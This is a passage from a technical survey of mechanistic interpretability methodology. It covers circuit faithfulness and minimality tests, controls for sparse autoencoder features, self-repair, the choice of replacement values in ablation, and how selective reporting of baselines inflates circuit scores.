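| Docstring | Four-layer | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
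| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but in their detailed results fewer than half of its connections stand out from random ones. In GPT-2 small, they could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal.

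The circuits did much better on the lenient tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this held for all but the docstring circuit. So these circuits are far from random, even though most fail the strict tests.

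When the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, ablating the entire model did less damage on IOI and greater-than than ablating only the circuit. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

In all three strict tests, a circuit passes unless the data contradict the ideal. A test with too little data would therefore pass almost any circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a flawed one. This matters for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test (*p* = 0.669) on a dataset of only 40 sequences. The compiled circuits can't show this, because they only test whether good circuits are rejected. They can't show even that for the equivalence test, because a compiled circuit always ties with its model and the test can't handle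 ties. A better check of sensitivity would be to damage a compiled circuit on purpose, for example by leaving out one connection or adding a useless one, and count how often each test rejects it.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later refined part of this approach by distinguishing several kinds of minimality. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. *Local* minimality requires that removing any one component breaks the circuit, and *cardinal* minimality is stronger still. Shi and colleagues' test checks connections one at a time, so it is closest to local minimality.

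A locally minimal circuit can still be too large. Suppose one connection adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2. Removing either changes the score a lot, but removing both leaves it the same. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) checked every combination of connections in 19 small circuits, and the worst had 12 connections when three would have been enough. This check is practical only for small circuits because the number of combinations doubles with each added connection.

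Researchers often look at early results before deciding what to test next or when to stop, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates that remain valid under this kind of adaptive testing.

### Three acceptance rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates two kinds of test. A *descriptive test* measures a property that defines the candidate, such as how strongly a feature's activity is associated with a word. A *consequence test* checks something else that should follow if the interpretation is right, such as whether removing the feature harms prediction of that word. The study then defines three rates:

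- The *null acceptance rate* is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the descriptive test accepts.
- The *positive acceptance rate* is the share of genuine candidates that it accepts, which is its sensitivity.
- The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of accepted candidates, excluding the nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

An example from physics shows why the first two belong together. A simplified model of a physical system should predict its own future, but a model that sets everything to zero can do that too. On systems with a known answer, a test of self-prediction accepted 47 of 72 empty models. When the study also required models to preserve chosen measurements of the original system, the two tests together accepted none of the 72 empty models and all 24 genuine ones.

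The study's main interpretability experiment used sparse autoencoders trained on two layers of Pythia 160M and two of Pythia 410M. It matched each feature with the next token most overrepresented when the feature was active. The descriptive test accepted the feature if that token was more than four times as common when the feature was active as in the text overall.

The study tested four null features in each of the four settings: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same real direction with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active. The test rejected all 16, but they were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4. Even the noisy copies had lost almost all the enrichment of the originals, which scored between 137 and 187.

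For the consequence test, the study took the 150 most enriched features in each setting and subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream. A feature passed if this harmed prediction of its associated token, and harmed it significantly more than prediction elsewhere. Each feature had up to three matched controls, which were features from the same layer with similar activity but a different associated token. Of the 600 features, 405 had enough examples and a suitable control.

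Ablation supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the matched controls (95% interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). Enrichment is therefore informative, but a descriptive test that had rejected every null still accepted many features that ablation did not support.

The study fixed its analysis plan before the first run with matched controls, but changed several parts after seeing the results, including the definition of a feature's token and the number of controls. In the first run, before these changes, the rate was 0.46, against 0.07 for the controls. The large difference therefore doesn't depend on the changes, although the very low final rate for the controls partly does.

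### When the positive control fails

More than half of the enriched features failed the ablation test, either because they lack the proposed effect or because the test missed it. To find out how much the test misses, the study ablated the gradient direction of each token's logit in place of the feature, as a positive control.

| Setting | Enriched features supported | Positive control detected | Positive control with the wrong sign |
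|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

In the two Pythia 160M settings, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it also detected 90% of real features, with negligible false positives, about 44% of the enriched features would be real (0.40/0.90), and most of the negative results would be correct. But a direction chosen for its influence on the token is probably easier to detect than an ordinary feature, so the test's sensitivity to real features could be lower. The study also used the same score to decide which settings had a valid positive control and to measure detection, so the 90% figure may be too high.

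In layer 8 of Pythia 410M, the positive control had the wrong sign in 93% of cases: ablation harmed the chosen token less than it harmed other predictions. This may be because a gradient shows which way to move an activation to raise the token's logit, while ablation sets the activation's component along that direction to zero. If that component is negative, ablation raises the logit.

The 0.07 is a poor estimate of the test's sensitivity because the planted effect was usually not the intended one. The test supported 42% of the real features in that layer and only 2% of their matched controls, so it can detect some effects there, and those positive results still count. The results for the other 58% can't be read as evidence of no effect, because it is unknown how many real effects the test would have missed.

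The study also switched each feature on where it was normally inactive. Of the 222 features that ablation did not support, 100 passed this second test. This test had no matched controls, so some of these effects may not be specific to the feature. But some features may really influence a token even though removing them has little effect, perhaps because another part of the model compensates.

### Missed effects from self-repair

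*Self-repair* occurs when later components compensate for an ablation, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar behaviour in a larger language model. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer had a greater effect on the output, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so self-repair doesn't require training with parts disabled.

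Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two quantities. A head's *direct effect* is the amount that its output adds straight to the right token's logit, without passing through other components. If nothing later in the model responds to the ablation, the logit should change by as much as the direct effect does. Any difference is self-repair:

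$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text reduces this effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the logit would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda ran this test on a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia 1B and found self-repair for many individual heads. They also found it in other models. The self-repair was usually incomplete on average and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

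Some self-repair needs no backup component at all. Layer normalization divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to its size. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S′* and everything that remains becomes larger. In the simplest case, where no other component responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

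With an invented logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. The logit difference is affected much less, because the same 2% would add only about 0.07 to a difference of 3.56. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Another part of the self-repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is ablated.

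To tell a compensated mechanism from an absent one, a researcher can combine several measurements:

| Measurement | If the head plays no part | If other components compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in the intact model | Near zero | Often large |
| Ablation with later components held at their original activations | Little change | A clear drop |
| Later components' direct effects after ablation | Little change | Some rise |
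| Ablation together with suspected backups | No worse than ablating the backups alone | Much worse than ablating either alone |

Holding later components fixed prevents them from compensating, but also from using the head's output normally. An early head, such as one that detects a repeated name, may affect the answer only through later heads. For such a head, it is better to hold only the suspected backups fixed and let the rest of the model respond.

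*Circuit Condensation* points out that a ranking of components in the intact model may give the IOI backup heads little weight, because they mainly take over after the primary heads are ablated. The researcher therefore needs to rank the components again after the first ablation. Ablating the candidate and its backups together also removes more of the model, so it needs its own placebo, which ablates the candidate together with random heads from the same layers as the backups.

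A method's score on the purpose-built models is weak evidence of whether it can handle self-repair. Tracr's models have no layer normalization, and their programs contain no backups unless someone writes them in. InterpBench's training penalises compensation, because the output must change as the program predicts after each swap within the circuit. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a better positive control for self-repair, because researchers already know their function and their backups.

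## What replaces the removed activation: zero, mean, resampled, noisy and fitted values

Every ablation in the previous sections replaced an activation with another value. Huang used zeros, Wang and colleagues used an average, and Rushing and Nanda used an activation from unrelated text. Researchers can't leave the activation out, because later layers need a number in every position of the vector they read. The replacement value determines which information the ablation removes, and sometimes which components belong to the circuit.

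### Six common choices

Let *A*(*x*) be the activation of component *A* on prompt *x*. The usual replacement values are:

| Replacement | Value written in place of *A*(*x*) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[*A*(*X*)], the average over a set of reference prompts *X* |
| Resampled | *A*(*X*), for one reference prompt drawn at random |
| Corrupted | *A*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the corrupted copy of *x* |
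| Noisy | *A*(*x* + *ε*), where *ε* is random noise added to the embeddings of some tokens in *x* |
| Fitted | *c*, the constant that least disturbs the model's predictions |

Researchers don't use these names consistently. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses "resample ablation" only for the random draw and calls the paired version "counterfactual ablation". Both Miller et al. and Li and Subramani use "resample ablation" for values from corrupted prompts.

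To see what each choice removes, split the activation into two parts:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here *μ* is the mean over the reference prompts and *δ*(*x*) is the part specific to *x*. Zero ablation removes both parts. It is the easiest to implement, but Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Training with dropout could make it neutral because, as Li and Janson explain, the model learns to treat a zero as a sign that the component has no information. But retraining with dropout produces a different model, which probably spreads each task over more components.

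Mean ablation removes *δ*(*x*) and keeps *μ*. Resampling also keeps *μ* but replaces *δ*(*x*) with another prompt's *δ*, so the later layers receive wrong information instead of none. Li and Janson call the loss of information *deletion* and the insertion of misleading information *spoofing*. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that information is missing, the sensible prediction is 50% for each label, with a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If the component's value comes from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

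A corrupted value removes less information than any of these. For the prompt "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", the usual corrupted copy changes 1889 to 1801, so that every two-digit ending is about equally valid. The replacement keeps whatever the component encodes about the conflict or the century. Li and Janson classify this as a *partial* ablation because the value still depends on the original prompt. Replacing the activation with a zero, mean, resampled or fitted value is a *total* ablation because these values carry no information about that prompt. Adding noise is also partial, since some of the original embedding remains.

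### The reference prompts are part of the intervention

Mean and resampled values keep whatever is constant across the reference prompts. The next word in every IOI prompt is a name, so a mean over these prompts preserves the signal that a name should come next. A mean over ordinary web text would mostly remove that signal. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and means if it should include only the mechanism that selects which name.

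A mean over the clean prompts could keep even more information. One name occurs twice in every clean prompt, so a head that only signals that some name is repeated would have much the same output each time, and the mean would preserve it. Wang and colleagues removed that signal by averaging over prompts with three different names.

For mean ablation, researchers usually compute a separate mean for each token position. IOI prompts vary in length, so only the longest reach the last positions. Li and Janson noticed that if only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also left the padding token at the start of each prompt unchanged, because it is the same for every prompt and attention heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

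Resampling is even more sensitive to how well the prompts align token by token. The prompts in the year task share one template, so a resampled activation comes from the same position in an almost identical sentence. IOI uses many templates, so position 5 might be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on the year task and much more on IOI, which they attribute to mismatched tokens.

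### A worked example

A toy model with two components shows how much the replacement value can matter. Its output is *a* + *b*, with *a* = 2*s* and *b* = 3 + *s*, where *s* is +1 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones. On a clean prompt, *a* is 2, *b* is 4, and the output is 6. On a corrupted prompt, *a* is −2, *b* is 2, and the output is 0.

Suppose a researcher claims that *a* alone is the circuit, and tests this on a clean prompt by keeping *a* at 2 and ablating *b*:

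| Replacement for *b* | Value | Output | Faithfulness | Faithfulness with the fully ablated model as zero point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| Corrupted | 2 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Mean over equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts | 3 | 5 | 83% | 67% |
| Mean over clean prompts | 4 | 6 | 100% | Undefined |

The model and the circuit are the same in every row. Component *b* contributes a constant 3 and one unit of the signal *s*. Zero ablation removes both. The corrupted value keeps the constant but reverses the signal, while the mean over both kinds of prompt keeps the constant and removes the signal. The mean over clean prompts removes nothing because *s* never varies among them, so any circuit tested this way would score 100%.

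The last column uses the formula of Mueller and colleagues, which subtracts the output with every component ablated. With means over both kinds of prompt, that output is 0 + 3 = 3, so the score is (5 − 3)/(6 − 3), or 67%. This matches *a*'s share of the signal, two units out of three. With clean means, the fully ablated output is still 6, so the formula divides by zero, which is a useful sign that the ablation has removed nothing. The correction doesn't help with zeros, where the score is still 33%.

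### Why the correct circuit depends on the replacement value

Miller and colleagues show that even a model with a known mechanism may not have a single correct circuit. Their example is X-Proportion, the compiled Tracr model that computes the share of "x" tokens. The attention head that computes the average also has a direct connection from the input, but it uses only each token's position from that connection.

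Suppose a researcher replaces the activation on this connection with the one from another input. The third token may change from "c" to "x", but it is still the third token, so the positional information the head uses is the same. The output doesn't change, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. If the researcher writes zeros instead, the head loses the positions and the model fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit.

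Both answers follow from the definition of a circuit. A circuit *C* should be the smallest set of connections for which

$$M\big(x \mid A_i \leftarrow r_i \ \text{for every } A_i \notin C\big) \approx M(x)$$

where *M* is the model, *A*<sub>i</sub> is the activation on connection *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is its replacement value. Until the researcher specifies the replacement values, there is no way to check whether a given set satisfies the condition. The correct circuit for a set of prompts is therefore undefined without them. In X-Proportion, the choice amounts to deciding whether working out the positions is part of the task.

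The program clearly uses positions, but this doesn't settle the matter, because counting everything the program uses is the same as choosing zero ablation. A trained model also has no program to consult.

The ambiguity had already affected a positive control. Conmy and colleagues, who developed the circuit-finding method ACDC, counted the positional connection as correct when they tested ACDC and two other methods. All three methods used or approximated resampled values, and none fully recovered the expected circuit. Miller and colleagues removed from the answer key the connections that matter only under zero ablation, and adapted the other two methods to score connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, as they did for a second program that reverses a sequence. A sound method can fail a positive control because the answer key was based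 on a different replacement value.

### Activations the model does not normally produce

Replacing an activation with either zero or its mean can give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. For example, if a component outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never produces.

One of the main arguments for resampled and corrupted values is that they are real activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a real value can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation. Suppose two neurons only produce pairs of values within a distance of 1 from the origin, and two prompts give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first prompt with the second neuron's value from the second prompt gives (1, 1),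 which no prompt would produce because it is about 1.41 from the origin.

Li and Janson go further and argue that almost any change to an internal component takes the model outside its normal activations, because the components' values nearly determine one another. Whether this is a problem depends on how the later layers respond. Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless if it doesn't affect those layers, and *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. They add that the same deviation can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another.

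Distance from natural activations doesn't reliably separate the two cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be slightly closer to natural activations than the others.

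A test on neurons further along in the network worked better. Liu and Chen limited each of these neurons to the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of neurons was unnatural.

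In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The problem may therefore be uncommon in these models, although the test can miss unnatural combinations of neuron values that are each in the normal range. The figure also may not apply to ablation, because these interventions were meant to change the model's answer, not to remove information.

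### Noise and why researchers moved away from it

Adding noise was an early way to try to avoid writing corrupted prompts by hand. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* to find where a model stores facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually made the model stop giving the correct answer, and then restored clean activations to see which ones recovered it. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

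Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to a token with replacing it by another real token. On IOI, noise on the second occurrence of the repeated name lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.481 to 0.129. The size of the drop depends heavily on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the correct completion.

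Researchers who replace a token instead of adding noise don't have to choose a noise level. The corrupted prompt is ordinary text with its own answer, which is a natural wrong answer to use in the logit difference. Researchers can also swap the two prompts to run the test in the other direction. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that recent work had rarely used noise.

### Fitting a constant: optimal ablation

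Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could do without any information from a component. Their answer, *optimal ablation*, replaces the component with the constant

$$c = \arg\min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( M(X)\ \big\|\ M(X;\, A \leftarrow z) \big) \Big]$$

where *M*(*X*) is the full model's prediction and *M*(*X*; *A* ← *z*) is its prediction with *A* fixed at *z*. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same.

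No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A total ablation's replacement value doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is either a constant or a random draw from several constants. The expected loss from a random draw is the average of those constants' losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. This argument doesn't apply to corrupted values, because they vary with the prompt.

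There is no general formula for the constant *c*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. They fit a separate constant for each token position when ablating single components, but use one constant per component at all positions when testing circuits. The best constants depend on which components are ablated together, so Li and Janson fit them during the circuit search and again for the final test.

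If everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean. In the worked example, fitting *b* on both kinds of prompt gives 3.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation for the median component was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. All four methods remove everything the component conveys about the prompt, so the extra loss under the other three can't come from missing information. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. Some extra loss was inevitable because optimal ablation fits its replacement value to minimise this loss, but the size of the gap suggests that the other methods greatly overstate how much the model needs a component's information.

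Comparing how the methods rank components is less circular. Of these methods, optimal ablation gave the ranking closest to that from corrupted values, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for means and resampling and 0.59 for zeros. Optimal ablation also doesn't need paired prompts, which some tasks don't allow. For example, "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" differ in length, so their tokens don't line up after "is".

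Li and Janson also compared IOI circuits that kept 1,000 connections. The best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under corrupted values and 62% less than the best under means. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, they replaced the noise with a fitted embedding. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the fitted embedding. The higher peak is partly expected, because Li and Janson chose the embedding to maximise recovery. The lower recovery in the middle layers is harder to explain by that choice, but nobody knows where the model stores these facts.

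The main objection is that a constant fitted to keep the model working may restore function the ablation was supposed to remove. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may elicit mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The Backup Name Mover Heads are a reason to doubt this, since they are spare mechanisms that GPT-2 small has even for IOI.

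A single constant can't indicate which name is right on a particular prompt, but it can supply anything the right answers have in common. In the worked example, a constant fitted only on clean prompts would be 4, which restores the full output. A circuit test also fits many constants at once. GPT-2 small has 18,432 numbers to adjust, with 64 for each of 144 heads and 768 for each of 12 MLP blocks.

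Liu and Chen provide some indirect evidence that optimisation exploits pathways that push neurons outside their normal ranges. When they ran distributed alignment search on models with such pathways planted in them, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. But a fitted constant has much less freedom than this method, which changes the activation differently for each prompt and aims to change the answer.

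A placebo would test the objection more directly. The researcher would fit constants for random circuits of the same size and score all the circuits on new prompts with balanced answers. If the random circuits also recovered most of the behaviour, much of the recovery would be due to the fitted constants.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Mueller and colleagues used edge attribution patching to search for circuits with three kinds of replacement value, then tested all the circuits with corrupted values. The distance in the table is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the search identified the connections in their model with a known IOI circuit, so higher is better.

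| Values used in the search | Distance, GPT-2 small on IOI | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B on IOI | Area under the ROC curve, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Fitted | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Corrupted values performed clearly best on GPT-2 small, but Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search matched the test. On the known circuit, corrupted values did slightly worse than the other two, but such small differences from one model don't show which method is better. Mueller and colleagues also fitted their constants before searching for the circuit, which may put optimal ablation at a disadvantage.

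Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum, so that 1 + 1 becomes 3. Ablating the heads behind this behaviour reduced the share of off-by-one answers to 0% and raised that of ordinary sums to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

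In other studies, the conclusion changed with the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from. The advantage was significant in every model with resampled values (*p* ≤ 0.028) but in none with means, and it disappeared with zeros. The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than real specialisation. However, the core shared by all the circuits had almost no accuracy under mean ablation in the larger models, which makes the result with means harder to interpret.

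Circuits for the same task can differ in how much their scores depend on the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* built its circuits with corrupted values and then tested some of them with means. On the docstring task, a circuit of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 with means, while one of the same size in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits are more sensitive to the replacement value when more connections are ablated.

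Zeroing can also make the wrong components look faithful. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit with a set of "Near-zero" heads. In Llama-3B, keeping only the near-zero heads and zeroing the rest gave the highest faithfulness for several languages, yet zeroing only the near-zero heads did much less harm than zeroing the circuit. The study suggests that other heads may perform the same function, or that zeroing the rest may remove heads that interfere with the task.

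The choice should therefore follow from the claim the researcher wants to test:

| Replacement value | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the behaviour need anything from this component, including its constant output? | Later layers may never normally receive a zero |
| Mean | Does the behaviour need the information that varies across the reference prompts? | The mean keeps any part of the task that the prompts share |
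| Resampled | Does the behaviour survive if this component's output comes from an unrelated prompt? | The new value may conflict with the rest of the prompt |
| Corrupted | Does the behaviour need what distinguishes this prompt from its corrupted copy? | The test misses anything the two prompts share |
| Noisy | Does the behaviour need the exact identity of certain input tokens? | The result depends on the noise level |
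| Fitted | How well could the model do with no information about the prompt from this component? | The constant may restore function |

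## How baseline choice can make a circuit look clean

In the last section's worked example, the same circuit scored anywhere from 33% to 100% depending on what replaced the other component. This makes *baseline shopping* possible, which means trying several replacement values, comparison groups or metrics and reporting only the most favourable. The circuit will then look cleaner than it is, even if every number in the paper is correct. How much this matters in practice depends on how much a real circuit's score changes when a researcher varies details that seem unimportant.

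### The IOI circuit under other methods

Miller and colleagues measured this for the IOI circuit, whose published faithfulness is 87%. They list six choices behind any ablation test of a circuit:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or sparse features |
| What to ablate | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (the connection between two components), or branches (complete paths from input to output) |
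| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noisy |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement |

Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads at specific token positions, using means over about seven three-name prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied these details:

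| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at specific positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower for heads (*p* = 0.00001), with no significant difference for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the means over more prompts | Higher |
| Divide on each prompt and then average | Much higher |

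Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

The result for edges is the most awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges. When a researcher ablates only the heads outside the circuit, the heads inside it can still exchange information through edges that the circuit does not include. The 87% figure is therefore for a somewhat larger circuit than the one they described.

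The reference set probably matters because a mean over a handful of prompts is still biased towards the names in those prompts, which can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Averaging over more names removes most of that bias.

The order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's score a lot. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Dividing first weights every prompt equally, including those where the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%.

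Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points under a single method. Prompts that repeat the first name ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to") scored consistently higher than those that repeat the second. An average of 87% can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit does far too well with others on which it fails. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should also have low variance across prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

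Later tests disagree about whether the circuit usually performs better or worse than the full model. In their equivalence test, Shi and colleagues found that the circuit outscored the model on only 24% of prompts. But Miller and colleagues found a median above 100% for edges, which means the circuit beat the model on more than half of the prompts.

Miller and colleagues also re-tested the docstring circuit, which its discoverers had evaluated by replacing head outputs with resampled values. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit performed much better with mean values than with resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its description lowered its scores, which suggests that its components are also important at other positions.

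### Why the flattering replacement depends on the claim

To test faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and hope for little damage, so a mild replacement value makes the circuit look better. A harsh value has that effect in a necessity test, where they ablate the circuit itself and hope for a lot of damage.

The two-component example shows both effects. On a clean prompt, the output is *a* + *b* = 2 + 4 = 6, and the claimed circuit contains only *a*.

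| Replacement value | Faithfulness of *a* | Necessity of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 33% | 33% |
| Corrupted | 67% | 67% |
| Mean over clean and corrupted prompts | 83% | 33% |
| Mean over clean prompts | 100% | 0% |

A researcher who takes the best figure from each column can report a faithfulness of 100% and a necessity of 67%, even though no single replacement value produces both. The 100% comes from an ablation that removes nothing, and the 67% from one that reverses the signal. Reporting the replacement value for each test doesn't solve this, because a reader will naturally assume that both figures describe one circuit under the same test.

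Measuring both scores from the fully ablated model makes such a mismatch easier to notice. If *r*<sub>a</sub> and *r*<sub>b</sub> are the replacement values, the faithfulness of *a* becomes

$$\frac{(a + r_b) - (r_a + r_b)}{(a + b) - (r_a + r_b)} = \frac{a - r_a}{a + b - r_a - r_b}$$

Its necessity, (*a* + *b*) − (*r*<sub>a</sub> + *b*) divided by the same denominator, is the same number. With the mean over clean and corrupted prompts, both scores are 67% instead of 83% and 33%. In a model that only adds its components together, a gap between the two scores must come from different replacement values or different zero points. Real networks can also have a gap because their components interact, for example when a backup head takes over, so a large gap needs an explanation.

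*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation to measure both faithfulness and "completeness". It ablates everything outside the circuit to measure faithfulness and the circuit itself to measure completeness, and compares both results with the fully ablated model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, because ablating it does as much damage as ablating everything.

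The replacement that does the least damage also varies between models. The appendix to the paper *Causal scrubbing* gives an example of a model with three modules. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but training with dropout has taught it to use module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. Zeroing module 2 therefore does almost no damage, although researchers often describe zeroing as harsh. Replacing module 2's output with its output on another input does a lot of damage.

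The same appendix describes a regression model whose predictions rise when a module is set to its mean value, even though the module is irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation therefore makes the module look important on data where the predictions are already too high, but improves the predictions where they are too low.

### How much selection can add

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit in 12 ways, and each test gives a score that varies around a true value of 70 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be about 86 on average, or about 1.63 standard deviations above the true value. A researcher who reports only the highest score will overstate the true value by about 16 points on average.

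Significance tests have the same problem. If there is no effect, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one in 12 independent tests is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

Variants of an ablation test are rarely independent, because they usually share a model, a circuit and many of the same prompts. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected best score is

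$$70 + 1.63 \times 10 \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

| Correlation between variants | Expected best score | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 82 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 75 | 12% |
| 1 | 70 | 5% |

The last column assumes one-sided tests. Correlation between the variants reduces the gain from selection, but the gain disappears only if all the variants always give the same result. Requiring *p* < 0.05/12, or about 0.004, keeps the chance of a false positive at or below 5% whatever the correlation. A reader can make that correction only if the researcher reports all 12 tests.

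This calculation applies better to random seeds and prompt samples than to replacement values. Different seeds give noisy estimates of one quantity, so more data brings them closer together. Ablating heads and ablating edges measure different quantities, so the gap between them would remain even with a million prompts, and there is no single true score of 70. Choosing among the variants can still mislead, but how much depends on how widely they differ, and a confidence interval around the chosen score won't show that.

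### Comparison groups, seeds, metrics and zero points

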